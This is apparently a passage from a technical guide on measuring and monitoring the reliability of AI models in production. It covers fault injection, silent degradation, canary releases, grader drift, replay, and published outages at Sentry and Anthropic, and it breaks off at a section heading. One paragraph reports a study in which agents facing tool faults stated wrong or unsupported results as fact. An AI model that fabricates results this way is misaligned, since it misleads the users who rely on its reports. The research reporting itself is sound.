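Published figures have the same problem. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines the recovery success rate as recovered faults divided by detected faults. Yet one of its tables gives a rate of 32.3% for a system that completed 99.3% of its tasks. The numbers in that table are consistent only if the denominator is all runs, including those without a fault. Roughly 33% of runs needed recovery, and the system recovered about 98% of those.

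Recovery time is the time from the start of a fault until correct service resumes. For an outage, the insurer needs to record when the fault began, when the system or an engineer switched to the fallback, and when customers started getting correct answers again. Correct answers can resume long before the provider repairs its model, or well after the switch if the fallback works badly at first. With only a few outages a year, listing every recovery time is better than averaging them.

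Recovery time also matters within a single request. If the assistant waits 20 seconds for each of four attempts, the customer waits at least 80 seconds before the fallback starts. Google recommends setting one deadline for the whole request and giving each step only the time that remains. With a 30-second deadline, the main model would get one attempt of 20 seconds and the second model would get the last ten. The insurer should count a request as failed if the customer closes the window while waiting. If it leaves these requests out, its average recovery time will look better the longer people have to wait.

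### The Sentry outage of February 21, 2026

Handling a fault badly can do more damage than the fault itself. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, has an AI debugging agent called Seer. In February 2026, Seer's summaries of software issues stopped working for most requests in the European Union. *Seer fixes Seer* (Dubey) gives the company's account of why.

Seer used a Gemini model that Google Cloud hosts in several European regions. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one of them, europe-west1, and was using only about 12% of it. In the others it bought capacity as needed, with no guarantee of getting it during busy periods. Sentry's code also had a kind of circuit breaker that temporarily removed a region from the rotation if it produced six failures within a short window. The rule was sensible because an error takes two to four seconds to come back and one debugging session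 can make 50 to 100 model calls.

The outage then developed in five steps:

1. The model became intermittently unavailable in europe-west1, and some calls there timed out.
2. Six failures accumulated, and the code removed the region. Sentry's US system had an exception that protected reserved capacity from this rule, but nobody had added one for the EU.
3. All the traffic moved to the regions without reserved capacity.
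4. Europe-west4 ran out of capacity, returned errors and was removed. Europe-central2 followed.
5. Within minutes no EU region was left, and every further call failed immediately.

Between 80% and 90% of requests for summaries failed, and Sentry recorded about 42,000 errors. Most calls to europe-west1 still succeeded throughout the incident, so most customers would probably have got their summaries if the code had kept sending traffic there. A standard alert detected the outage, and Seer's analysis of the errors pointed to the removal rule. Engineers then recognized that the rule should never have applied to the reserved region. The fix took six lines of code, and failure rates returned to normal within minutes of its release.

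According to Google's chapter, when a system avoids servers that have returned errors, it loses their remaining capacity and puts more load on the other servers, which then start returning errors too.

The most useful early measure would have been each region's success rate when the rule removed it. A region that handles 1,000 calls in the window and fails on six has a success rate of 99.4%, but the rule treats it like a region that failed all six of its calls. Sentry had set the threshold months earlier, when its load was different. Recording total calls as well as failures lets an operator count how often the breaker cuts off a region that is mostly working. One such removal of europe-west1 before February 21 would have exposed the flaw.

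Dubey doesn't mention any earlier removal. If there was none, only a deliberate test could have caught the problem, because there was nothing for ordinary monitoring to detect. Sentry could have simulated six timeouts from europe-west1 in a test copy of the EU system and checked whether the region stayed in the rotation.

Sentry is now replacing the count with an error rate. This is an improvement, but would not be enough without the exception. "Most calls succeeding" could mean that 30% were failing, in which case a breaker set at 10% would still have removed the region.

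### Why outage reports are a poor guide to fault rates

The insurer may want to compare its own 5,000 faults with outside figures. The best-known recent ones come from Ookla, which analyzed reports on Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarizes the method. Ookla used 3.72 million US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. It defined a high-signal disruption day as one on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period.

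Ookla counted six such days across the four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

These counts depend on popularity as well as reliability. Suppose a service receives 20 reports on an ordinary day for most of the period, so its threshold is 200. If its user base then grows sixfold and its reliability doesn't change, an ordinary day brings 120 reports, and a problem can cross the threshold by less than doubling reports instead of multiplying them by ten. Claude's history partly fits this pattern, since its reports were near zero in early 2025 and reached a sustained level only from mid-July. Its outages could still be real, and one month's growth in users probably doesn't fully explain why reports in March 2026 were nearly three times February's.

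The effect is the opposite for a service that was already popular, because its high median makes smaller outages hard to see. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including one with about 68,000.

User reports also don't show where a fault lies. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists the application, the login service, the cloud platform and network routing as possible causes of what looks to users like an AI outage. The insurer can use the dates to check whether its own log recorded a fault on the same day. To calculate a fault rate, it needs to divide its own failed calls by its total calls.

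### Injecting faults deliberately

Real faults are a poor test of fault handling, even when the operator counts them well, because some kinds may not have occurred yet. An insurer that has had 5,000 timeouts but no truncated database replies has no evidence of how its system handles truncated replies. Fault injection fills such gaps by causing selected faults on purpose and observing what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reasons for injecting communication faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.

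Several experiments have now tested how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) handle faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran 1,280 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some runs included timeouts, rate limits (refusals after too many requests), incomplete replies or changed data formats. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates runs from about −3 to +31 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

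The comparison of fault types is also weak. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits. Each fault type had 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were old by 2026.

In a broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. They injected faults into 20% of calls and divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them, capping the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1, which appears to show that newer agents handle faults almost perfectly.

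The injector's design explains at least part of that result. In the published pseudocode, the injector retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that still fail is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. Of the injected faults, 90% are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, which are all obvious to the agent. Only 5% are incomplete replies, so an agent would encounter one in about a thousand calls. The study shows that agents cope with occasional, obvious errors after the injector has done most of the retrying.

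Agents are much worse at noticing a fault when it leaves no error message. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks and injected a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% may come from general suspicion. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no significant difference.

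In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined the final answers that agents gave users. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, injected nine types of fault and compared the answers from 2,100 runs with the known correct ones. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1%, they failed honestly, either giving no result or reporting that they couldn't get the data. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

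| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Permission errors almost always prevented a correct answer, but most of those runs ended in something close to a safe stop. Truncated data was more dangerous. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% may be too low for truncation that changes the data, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

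Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the faulty reply. Misleading partial data led to wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for an explicit message that the data was unavailable. This is good evidence that the content of a faulty reply affects the error rate, not just the type of task in which the fault occurs.

One tested remedy, a second model combined with code that checks answers against the tools' outputs, cut wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated data. The check can miss truncation because a total calculated from half the rows matches the half that arrived. The insurer would do better to have the database return the expected number of rows with every reply, so that ordinary code can detect a shortfall before the model sees the data.

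Checking can work very well when the checker has the right information. In one of Babu and Agrawal's experiments, tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible results. Systems without a verification step passed on undetected errors 13.2% to 17.6% of the time, and the system with verification never did. This is a best case, because the tools were simulated and their correct outputs were known. Matching the remedy to the fault, such as refreshing old data instead of requesting it again, also helped in this study. With one recovery attempt allowed, this approach completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries. With five attempts, the rates were 100% and 99.2%.

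*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents running on faulty hardware, reports that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word) until it reached its output limit, so the surrounding code has to detect that loop and start the fallback.

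### Running the tests safely

The insurer should start with a copy of the assistant that has no access to real claims. The copy's code can intercept calls to the model or database and return a timeout, an error or a truncated reply. Each test request should also run several times without a fault. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, the figure was 59.6%, which is within ordinary variation. A tester who compared the timeout runs with a single fault-free run could have blamed the timeout for a 40% failure rate. Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

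A test copy may differ from the live system in important ways, as Sentry's US and EU deployments did. Google therefore suggests also testing on a small part of production, with spare capacity ready in case the automatic protections fail. Blocking the main model for 1% of the insurer's requests for one day causes about 333 faults. At 78% usable coverage, about 73 customers get an error or a wrong answer, which uses less than 1% of the monthly error budget. The insurer can limit the harm further by having specialists check the fallback answers the same day and correct the wrong ones.

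The test also needs a stopping rule, such as ending automatically after 100 failures, and a person on duty who can end it sooner. Requests that open or change a claim should use test accounts. The log should mark every injected fault so that it isn't counted in the coverage figure for natural faults. Any failure that a real customer experiences still counts against the error budget.

If the system handles a fault in all 300 trials, its true failure rate for that fault could still be about 1%. When no trial fails, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so after only 80 trials the rate could be nearly 4%.

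Fault injection measures how the system responds to a fault, not how often the fault occurs. Suppose the assistant handles 99% of injected timeouts and 60% of injected truncated replies. If the insurer injects equal numbers of each, average coverage is 79.5%. If 95% of real faults are timeouts and the rest are truncated replies, coverage in live use is about 97%. The insurer needs its own fault counts to weight the results, and those counts are least reliable for truncated replies and other faults that raise no error. The tests cover only faults that somebody thought to inject. A new model version can also change the results.

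Small tests can also miss failures that appear only under heavy load. Blocking europe-west1 for 1% of Sentry's traffic would have shown that the code could remove the region, but probably not the collapse that followed, because the other regions could have absorbed that much traffic. Google recommends looking for such failures by increasing the load on each component until it breaks, then lowering the load and checking whether the component recovers without help.

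## Detecting performance lost between the AI component and other systems

To find faults that raise no error, the insurer has to look for their effect on performance. Performance can be lost between the AI component and other systems for many reasons, but most leave a sign in the trace if the insurer records the right fields.

### Causes and the signs they leave

| Cause | Example at the insurer | Sign in the trace |
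|---|---|---|
| Changed data format | The claims database renames a field, and the assistant reads it as empty | Fields in the tool result that used to hold values are now empty |
| Stale or poorer retrieval | New search settings rank the right policy passage too low | Old document dates, or different passages for the same question |
| Model replaced by its supplier | The provider serves a new version under the old name | A new model version in the response, or a sudden shift in answer length |
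| Prompt edit | A request for shorter answers makes the model leave out exceptions | A new prompt version, with shorter answers from the same minute |
| Lost conversation state | The assistant forgets the claim number | The prompt shrinks between turns, and the customer repeats details |
| Wrong routing | Coverage questions go to a model meant for status answers | The server group doesn't match the type of request |
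| Hardware or numerical differences | New processors round numbers differently | Answers to the same prompt differ by server or software version |
| Truncated tool results | The model receives 20 of a claim's 60 documents | The result was longer before delivery than after, or no longer parses |

Changed formats are easy to miss because the code often keeps running with whatever it can read. *LogicHunter* (2026) describes a tool for testing the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. The tool found 40 new bugs in three frameworks, and 32 of them caused silent failures. The largest group, 14 bugs, was in the code that connects to models and outside services.

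Truncation can destroy a lot of data while the usual indicators look normal. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems. The code around the model cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut left the JSON (a text format for structured data) invalid. The cut always removed the end of a result, so one field reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%.

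*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) suggests flagging possible truncation when a prompt fills more than 85% of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. That flag would never have gone off here, since the largest prompt filled 5.75% of the window. Sehgal and colleagues point out that an ordinary log doesn't help either, because it records what the model received, not what the tool produced. The insurer should record the length of every tool result before and after any truncation.

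The agent's answers also didn't reliably reveal the cut. When the researchers put the cut back into a repaired version, the agent found the culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut. But its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, because it had to find the answer another way. In a test on a real production trace, the cut removed all the evidence about the culprit. The agent was right in none of five runs with the cut and three of six with the repair, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

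When a query's results are truncated, telling the model how to narrow the query may help. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, agents narrowed their next query after 76.9% of truncations that came with this advice and 44.0% of those that came with only a marker. Only 50 truncations lacked the advice, and they may have occurred in different situations from the others.

### Changes on the supplier's side

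The insurer can inspect the hosted model less than any other part of the system. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) every hour for more than four months. Each query requested one token and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, which measure how strongly the model favors each. The researchers compared the average log probabilities in adjacent 24-query windows and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

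No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Hourly checks would cost only about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned them.

The same model can perform differently on different serving software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on six software packages with the same hardware and settings. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where one model's score ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. The gap was under six points in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, and one package, Ollama, had the lowest score in each of the five largest gaps. Average scores also understated how much the answers changed.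 In the case with the largest gap, Ollama's accuracy was 17 points lower than the reference software's, but its answers differed on 27% of questions.

Quality also varies between hosted services. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving the same open model and found that overall quality differed by up to 4.8 points. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports gaps of tens of points on harder tasks. The insurer should therefore test each endpoint it uses, even if two offer a model with the same name.

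### Running the same tasks on the component and the whole system

The insurer can write 500 test tasks with known answers, using fictional policyholders whose records it adds to the live database. It runs every task twice. In the component run, a script sends the model the question along with the correct policy passage and database record. In the whole-system run, the question enters at the gateway like any customer's. Since the tasks are identical, a gap between the two scores can't be due to one run having harder questions.

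Suppose the model passes 470 tasks on its own (94%) and the whole system passes 430 (86%). Comparing task by task gives more detail:

- 425 tasks pass both ways.
- 45 pass only in the component run.
- 5 pass only in the whole-system run.
- 25 fail both ways.

Engineers should start with the traces of the 45 tasks that the model can do but the system can't. The standard error of the eight-point gap is √(45 + 5 − 40² ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or about 1.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two runs had used separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.9 points.

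The next step is to replace the output of one part at a time with the correct output. If the whole system passes 460 tasks when a script supplies the right passage, retrieval accounts for about six of the eight points. Naveed and colleagues similarly say that the operator of a system with a retrieval step can't tell whether retrieval or generation caused a poor answer without assessing them separately. The contributions of the parts may not add up to the whole gap, because one answer can be wrong for two reasons.

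A steady eight-point gap is a known weakness. If it grows to 12 points, something between the parts has changed. The insurer should plot both scores as well as the difference, because a worse model from the supplier can lower both scores and leave the gap unchanged. It should also plot tool calls per task, which would have revealed the truncation in the Linux agent when accuracy did not.

### Tagging records by version and route

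To find out what changed, the insurer needs to know which version of every part served each request. Each trace should include:

- the release of the application code and its configuration
- the version of the prompt and of each tool's data format
- the build date of the document index
- the model version named in the provider's response
- the provider, region and server group, as far as the insurer can see them
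- the version of the grader, once someone or something has graded the answer

OpenTelemetry's conventions already include fields for the name of the model that generated a response and the reason the model stopped, which can show that an answer was cut off at the length limit. Configuration needs its own tag, because a defect can come from a configuration file rather than the code. *LIDL* (2026), a study of locating defects in software that uses language models, describes such a defect in the agent framework AutoGen.

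The insurer can then compare success rates by version and by route. If a new prompt and a new index go live on the same night, every later request has both, so tags can't separate their effects. The insurer can solve this by releasing them a few days apart, or by running all four combinations of old and new prompt and index on the 500 test tasks.

### How many graded requests a comparison needs

Suppose the insurer also grades answers by a stricter standard than the one in its robustness claim: they must be correct, complete and cite the right clause. Normally 80% pass. The number of graded requests it needs in each of two equal groups is approximately

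n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the normal success rate and p₂ is the rate after the drop. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives about 2,900 requests per group. Suppose instead that a fault affects only 0.8% of traffic, the share that Anthropic misrouted at the start of an incident in August 2025, and causes a 30-point drop on those requests. Anthropic published no figure for the drop, so the 30 points are an assumption. The overall average then falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points.

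| What the insurer compares | Success rate falls from 80% to | Graded requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, every request affected | 77% | 2,900 |
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 79.76% | 438,000 |
| A region with 8% of traffic that contains every affected request | 77% | 2,900 |
| The affected route against the others | 50% | 36 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured, so averaging the faulty route with healthy traffic multiplies it by about 12,000. Detecting the drop in the combined traffic would require grading 438,000 requests, which is 13 days of the insurer's entire traffic. Detecting it on the affected route alone would require 36 requests, which that route receives in a little over three hours. Finer groups would therefore help the insurer more than a bigger sample, provided that one of them closely matches the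 fault. Grouping by region would still dilute the drop tenfold in the region that contains the affected route.

Testing many groups produces more false alarms. With 50 routes and a 5% threshold, the insurer should expect two or three in each round. To limit them, it can divide the threshold by 50. This raises the sample needed to detect a 30-point drop from 36 to about 78 per group, which is little extra work. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same advantage of testing groups separately in a simulation where quality fell slightly in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked each topic separately did, with the same grading budget.

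Checking too often causes false alarms as well. In another of Li's experiments, rerunning an ordinary test at the 5% significance level after every new observation raised an alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. The insurer should fix the sample size in advance or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks.

The figures above also assume perfect grading. The automated grader described earlier, which catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, makes a three-point drop look like about 2.4 points, so the insurer needs about 4,100 requests per group instead of 2,900. Specialists would make fewer mistakes, but at five minutes an answer they would need about 480 hours to grade two groups of 2,900.

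### Canary releases, shadow traffic and continuous tests

A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic first and compares the results. With shadow traffic, the insurer copies real requests to the new version and discards its answers, so customers never see them. Continuous tests send artificial requests with known correct results, called probe requests, along the same path as customer requests.

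| Method | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Some customers get the worse version, and the release waits for enough graded answers | Small or slow losses, and supplier changes that affect both groups |
| Shadow traffic | A second set of model calls, and safe substitutes for tools that change data | How customers react, and the later turns of a conversation |
| Continuous tests | Model calls around the clock, and work to keep the correct answers current | Questions unlike the test tasks, and routes that no probe takes |

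The main difficulty with a canary is sample size. At 1% of the insurer's traffic, a canary takes almost nine days to receive 2,900 requests, and at 10% it takes less than a day. Either way, if the new version is three percentage points worse, about 87 more of those requests get a poor answer. A tiny canary is good for catching crashes and total breakdowns, but it can't show within an hour that answers are as good as before.

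*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta checks changes to thousands of services as it releases them. Its system compares machines that have a change with similar machines that don't, at the same moment. Daily cycles and traffic spikes then affect both groups, unlike in a before-and-after comparison. Engineers can skip a check on the smallest groups, where it has too little statistical power. Over a year Meta cut the checks' false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers try out each new rule on 30 days of past data. This matters because engineers stop investigating alarms that are usually false. But KL and colleagues note that a check can be so loose that it never fires and catches nothing, so the insurer also needs to test its rules on past failures.

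Customers don't see the new version's answers to shadow traffic, but that traffic can still harm the live service. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra et al., 2026) describes a related system at Meta, which sends recorded requests to new versions of its recommendation software while some of their calls still reach live services. One candidate version sent wrongly shaped data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines couldn't serve anyone until they restarted. In another case, old requests made an outdated model appear to be still in use, which delayed its removal. Meta now sends much of this traffic to separate copies of the services. Over 90 days, programs in those copies crashed or otherwise stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the ones that served users.

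The insurer's shadow version should therefore have read-only access to the claims database and a substitute for any tool that opens or changes a claim. It also needs its own limit on model calls, or it could use up the capacity that customers need.

Of the three methods, only continuous testing works when the insurer has changed nothing itself. Fifty probes an hour add 36,000 requests a month, or 3.6% of traffic. If the probes take random routes and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, only about ten probes a day would reach those servers. Probing every route directly is much more efficient, but it only tests whether each route works. Some probes should still enter the normal way to test whether the gateway chooses the right route.

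### When the grader changes or the correct answer comes late

If an automated grader's scores fall, the assistant may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. The grader is usually a model on another firm's servers, so it can change without notice, just as the assistant's model can.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models grade the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different justification for each. Its average score rose slightly, so someone who checked only the average would have thought the grader was a little more generous and missed that it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

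They propose an audit of about 200 grading calls before a new grader goes into use, and the remedy depends on the result:

- If all scores have shifted but their order is the same, convert the old scores to the new scale.
- If the order has changed, grade the old answers again with the new version.
- If most scores are now the same, don't use the new version for this task.

The audit has to use the kind of material the operator works with, because the same Mistral version could still tell good from bad when it graded code reviews. The insurer should treat the audit's thresholds as a starting point, since Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of their data and checked them on only two later pairs of models.

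Li's method detects unannounced changes to the grader, which an audit before a planned switch can't catch. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded. The current grader regularly rescores some of them. Their text never changes, so if the new scores drift away from the human grades, the drift comes from the grader, not the assistant. In tests with real changes to a grader, the method detected a new model version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the assistant. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The grader must score anchors often enough for the anchor alarm to go off before, or soon after, the alarm for the assistant. If the grader and the assistant change at once, the method identifies the grader as the cause, and the insurer has to check the assistant separately.

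Late or missing outcomes can also distort the measured success rate. Suppose the insurer samples 1,000 coverage answers from March. Four weeks later it knows the outcome of 700, and 616 of those answers were correct. The success rate among known outcomes is 88%, but the rate for the whole sample could be from 61.6% to 91.6%, depending on the other 300. Those 300 answers may well be less accurate than average, since disputed claims take longer to settle. The insurer can narrow the range by having specialists review a random 100 of them.

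It should also compare each month's answers after the same amount of time. If it compares April's answers after one week with March's after four, it is comparing quick, simple claims with a mix of simple and complex ones. Until the outcomes arrive, the exact checks on status answers and the 500 test tasks are better early signals.

### Separating integration problems from changed inputs with replay

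A fall in live performance can also mean that customers are asking harder questions. The insurer can test this with replay, which means running stored requests through the system again. Suppose the share of answers that pass the strict grade falls from 80% in March to 74% in June, after a storm. The insurer has kept 3,000 requests from each month and can still run March's version of the system:

| | March requests | June requests |
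|---|---|---|
| March system | 80% | 75% |
| June system | 79% | 74% |

Both versions score five points lower on the June requests than on the March requests. The June version scores one point lower than the March version on each set of requests, which could be chance. Most of the fall therefore comes from the change in inputs. If the June version had also scored 74% on the March requests, the insurer would need to look for a fault in the system.

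All four cells are worth filling in. If the March system had scored 80% on the June requests, both versions would handle March's questions about equally well, but the new one would fail on storm claims. A replay of March's requests alone would not show this failure.

The data used in a replay matters as much as the choice of requests. For example, the correct answer to a question about a claim's status can change between the original request and the replay. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that replay against live, changed data tests something different from replay against stored tool responses. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "mock replay" for replay against stored responses, in which a new model or prompt receives exactly the tool outputs that the old one received. Mock replay is suitable for testing the model or the prompt, but it can't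 detect a stale index or a renamed field, because the retrieval step and the database never run.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) offers a way around this with a tool that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In a replay, the developer chooses which of these steps run live, and the tool supplies the recorded outputs for the rest. To test a new index, for example, the insurer could run the search and the model live but use the recorded database result. If the new code calls a recorded step more or fewer times than the original did, the replay stops with an error instead of supplying the wrong record.

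Chawla and Koul tested the tool on six recorded failures, such as a refund for the wrong amount. They made 192 small changes to the code that prevented these failures. Replays with the tool running live flagged 51 of the changes, including every one that would have let the unsafe action through again. Replays that used recorded outputs for every step flagged none. Another 110 changes made no difference to the decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could catch them. Each stored request tests only one path through the code, so the insurer needs many stored requests. The experiment was also easier than real use, because the model was simulated and its answers never varied.

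Real models' outputs vary between runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often a replay takes the same action as the original. As with fault injection, the insurer should first compare the old version with itself. If two runs of the old version agree on 92% of requests and the old and new versions agree on 91%, the change had little effect. At Meta, 9% of the test runs for one ranking service compared a version with itself.

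Replay has several drawbacks. It can't reproduce the original server load, so a fault that appears only when the servers are busy may not recur. In a stored conversation, the customer's second message responds to the old system's first answer and may make no sense after a different one. The provider may also have withdrawn the March model, leaving only the score the insurer recorded at the time in the top row of the table. The stored requests contain personal data about claims, so the insurer has to remove or protect it and set a date for deleting the records.

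## Published cases of AI services that degraded without going down

The methods above are easier to judge against real faults. Anthropic has published accounts of six, none of which took the service down. Its September 2025 postmortem covers three faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and its April 2026 report covers three changes to Claude Code, its coding tool.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days between |
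|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler bug, in Claude Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 | 9 or 10 |
| The same bug, in Claude Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 12 | 17 or 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
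| Prompt line limiting answer length | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4 but did not finish rolling it out on its own platform until September 16. Anthropic gives both start dates for the compiler bug. The prompt line probably lasted only four days because engineers were already investigating complaints about the earlier changes.

### The server faults of August 2025

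On August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming million-token context window. Those servers gave worse answers to short requests, for reasons the company doesn't explain. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

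Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Undoing that change would probably have only brought the share of misrouted requests back to about 0.8%, because the routing fault was already there. An operator who finds the change behind a spike should therefore check whether the problem already existed at a lower rate.

The routing was also sticky, so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 coding sessions make 50 requests each, and 400 of the 50,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If every request is routed independently, about 330 sessions get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one. If each session stays on the server where it started, the overall error rate is the same, but eight sessions get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get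 none.

The real routing was in between. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many misrouted. A user stuck on a bad server couldn't fix the problem by asking again, while a colleague who tried the same question might see nothing wrong. Anthropic received contradictory reports like these. Operators with sticky routing should count affected conversations as well as affected requests, and should compare servers separately. Comparing them separately also takes far fewer graded answers.

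A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused the corrupted output. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might have an obvious syntax error. Ordinary software can detect many such errors without judging the answer, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

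Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28, or 56.5 hours, according to a status notice quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic ended the degradation by rolling back new server software for that model, and was doing the same for Opus 4. Anthropic's postmortem gives matching dates for corrupted output in both models, so it probably describes the same fault. But the corrupted output continued in Sonnet 4 until September 2. An operator that rolls back a change for one model should check every other model that received it.

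### The compiler bug and the workaround that hid it

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the most likely. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips have to compare their results to find the top candidates. Anthropic's code calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, could speed up some steps by converting them to 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits.

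In a simplified example of the failure, the best token has a probability of 0.4012. One step uses that value, while another uses a copy rounded to 0.40. If the code keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012, it drops the best token because the rounded copy is below the cutoff, and the model has to use a worse one.

Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the token selection code to fix the underlying problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together), the method returned completely wrong results. The bug's appearance also depended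 on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests. The test code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only prints its results, so a person has to read them. An automatic comparison of the approximate method with an exact one, over many batch sizes, might have caught the bug. But neighboring operations affected the bug, so a test of the method in isolation could still have passed. Anthropic now uses the exact method, although it is slightly slower.

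### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

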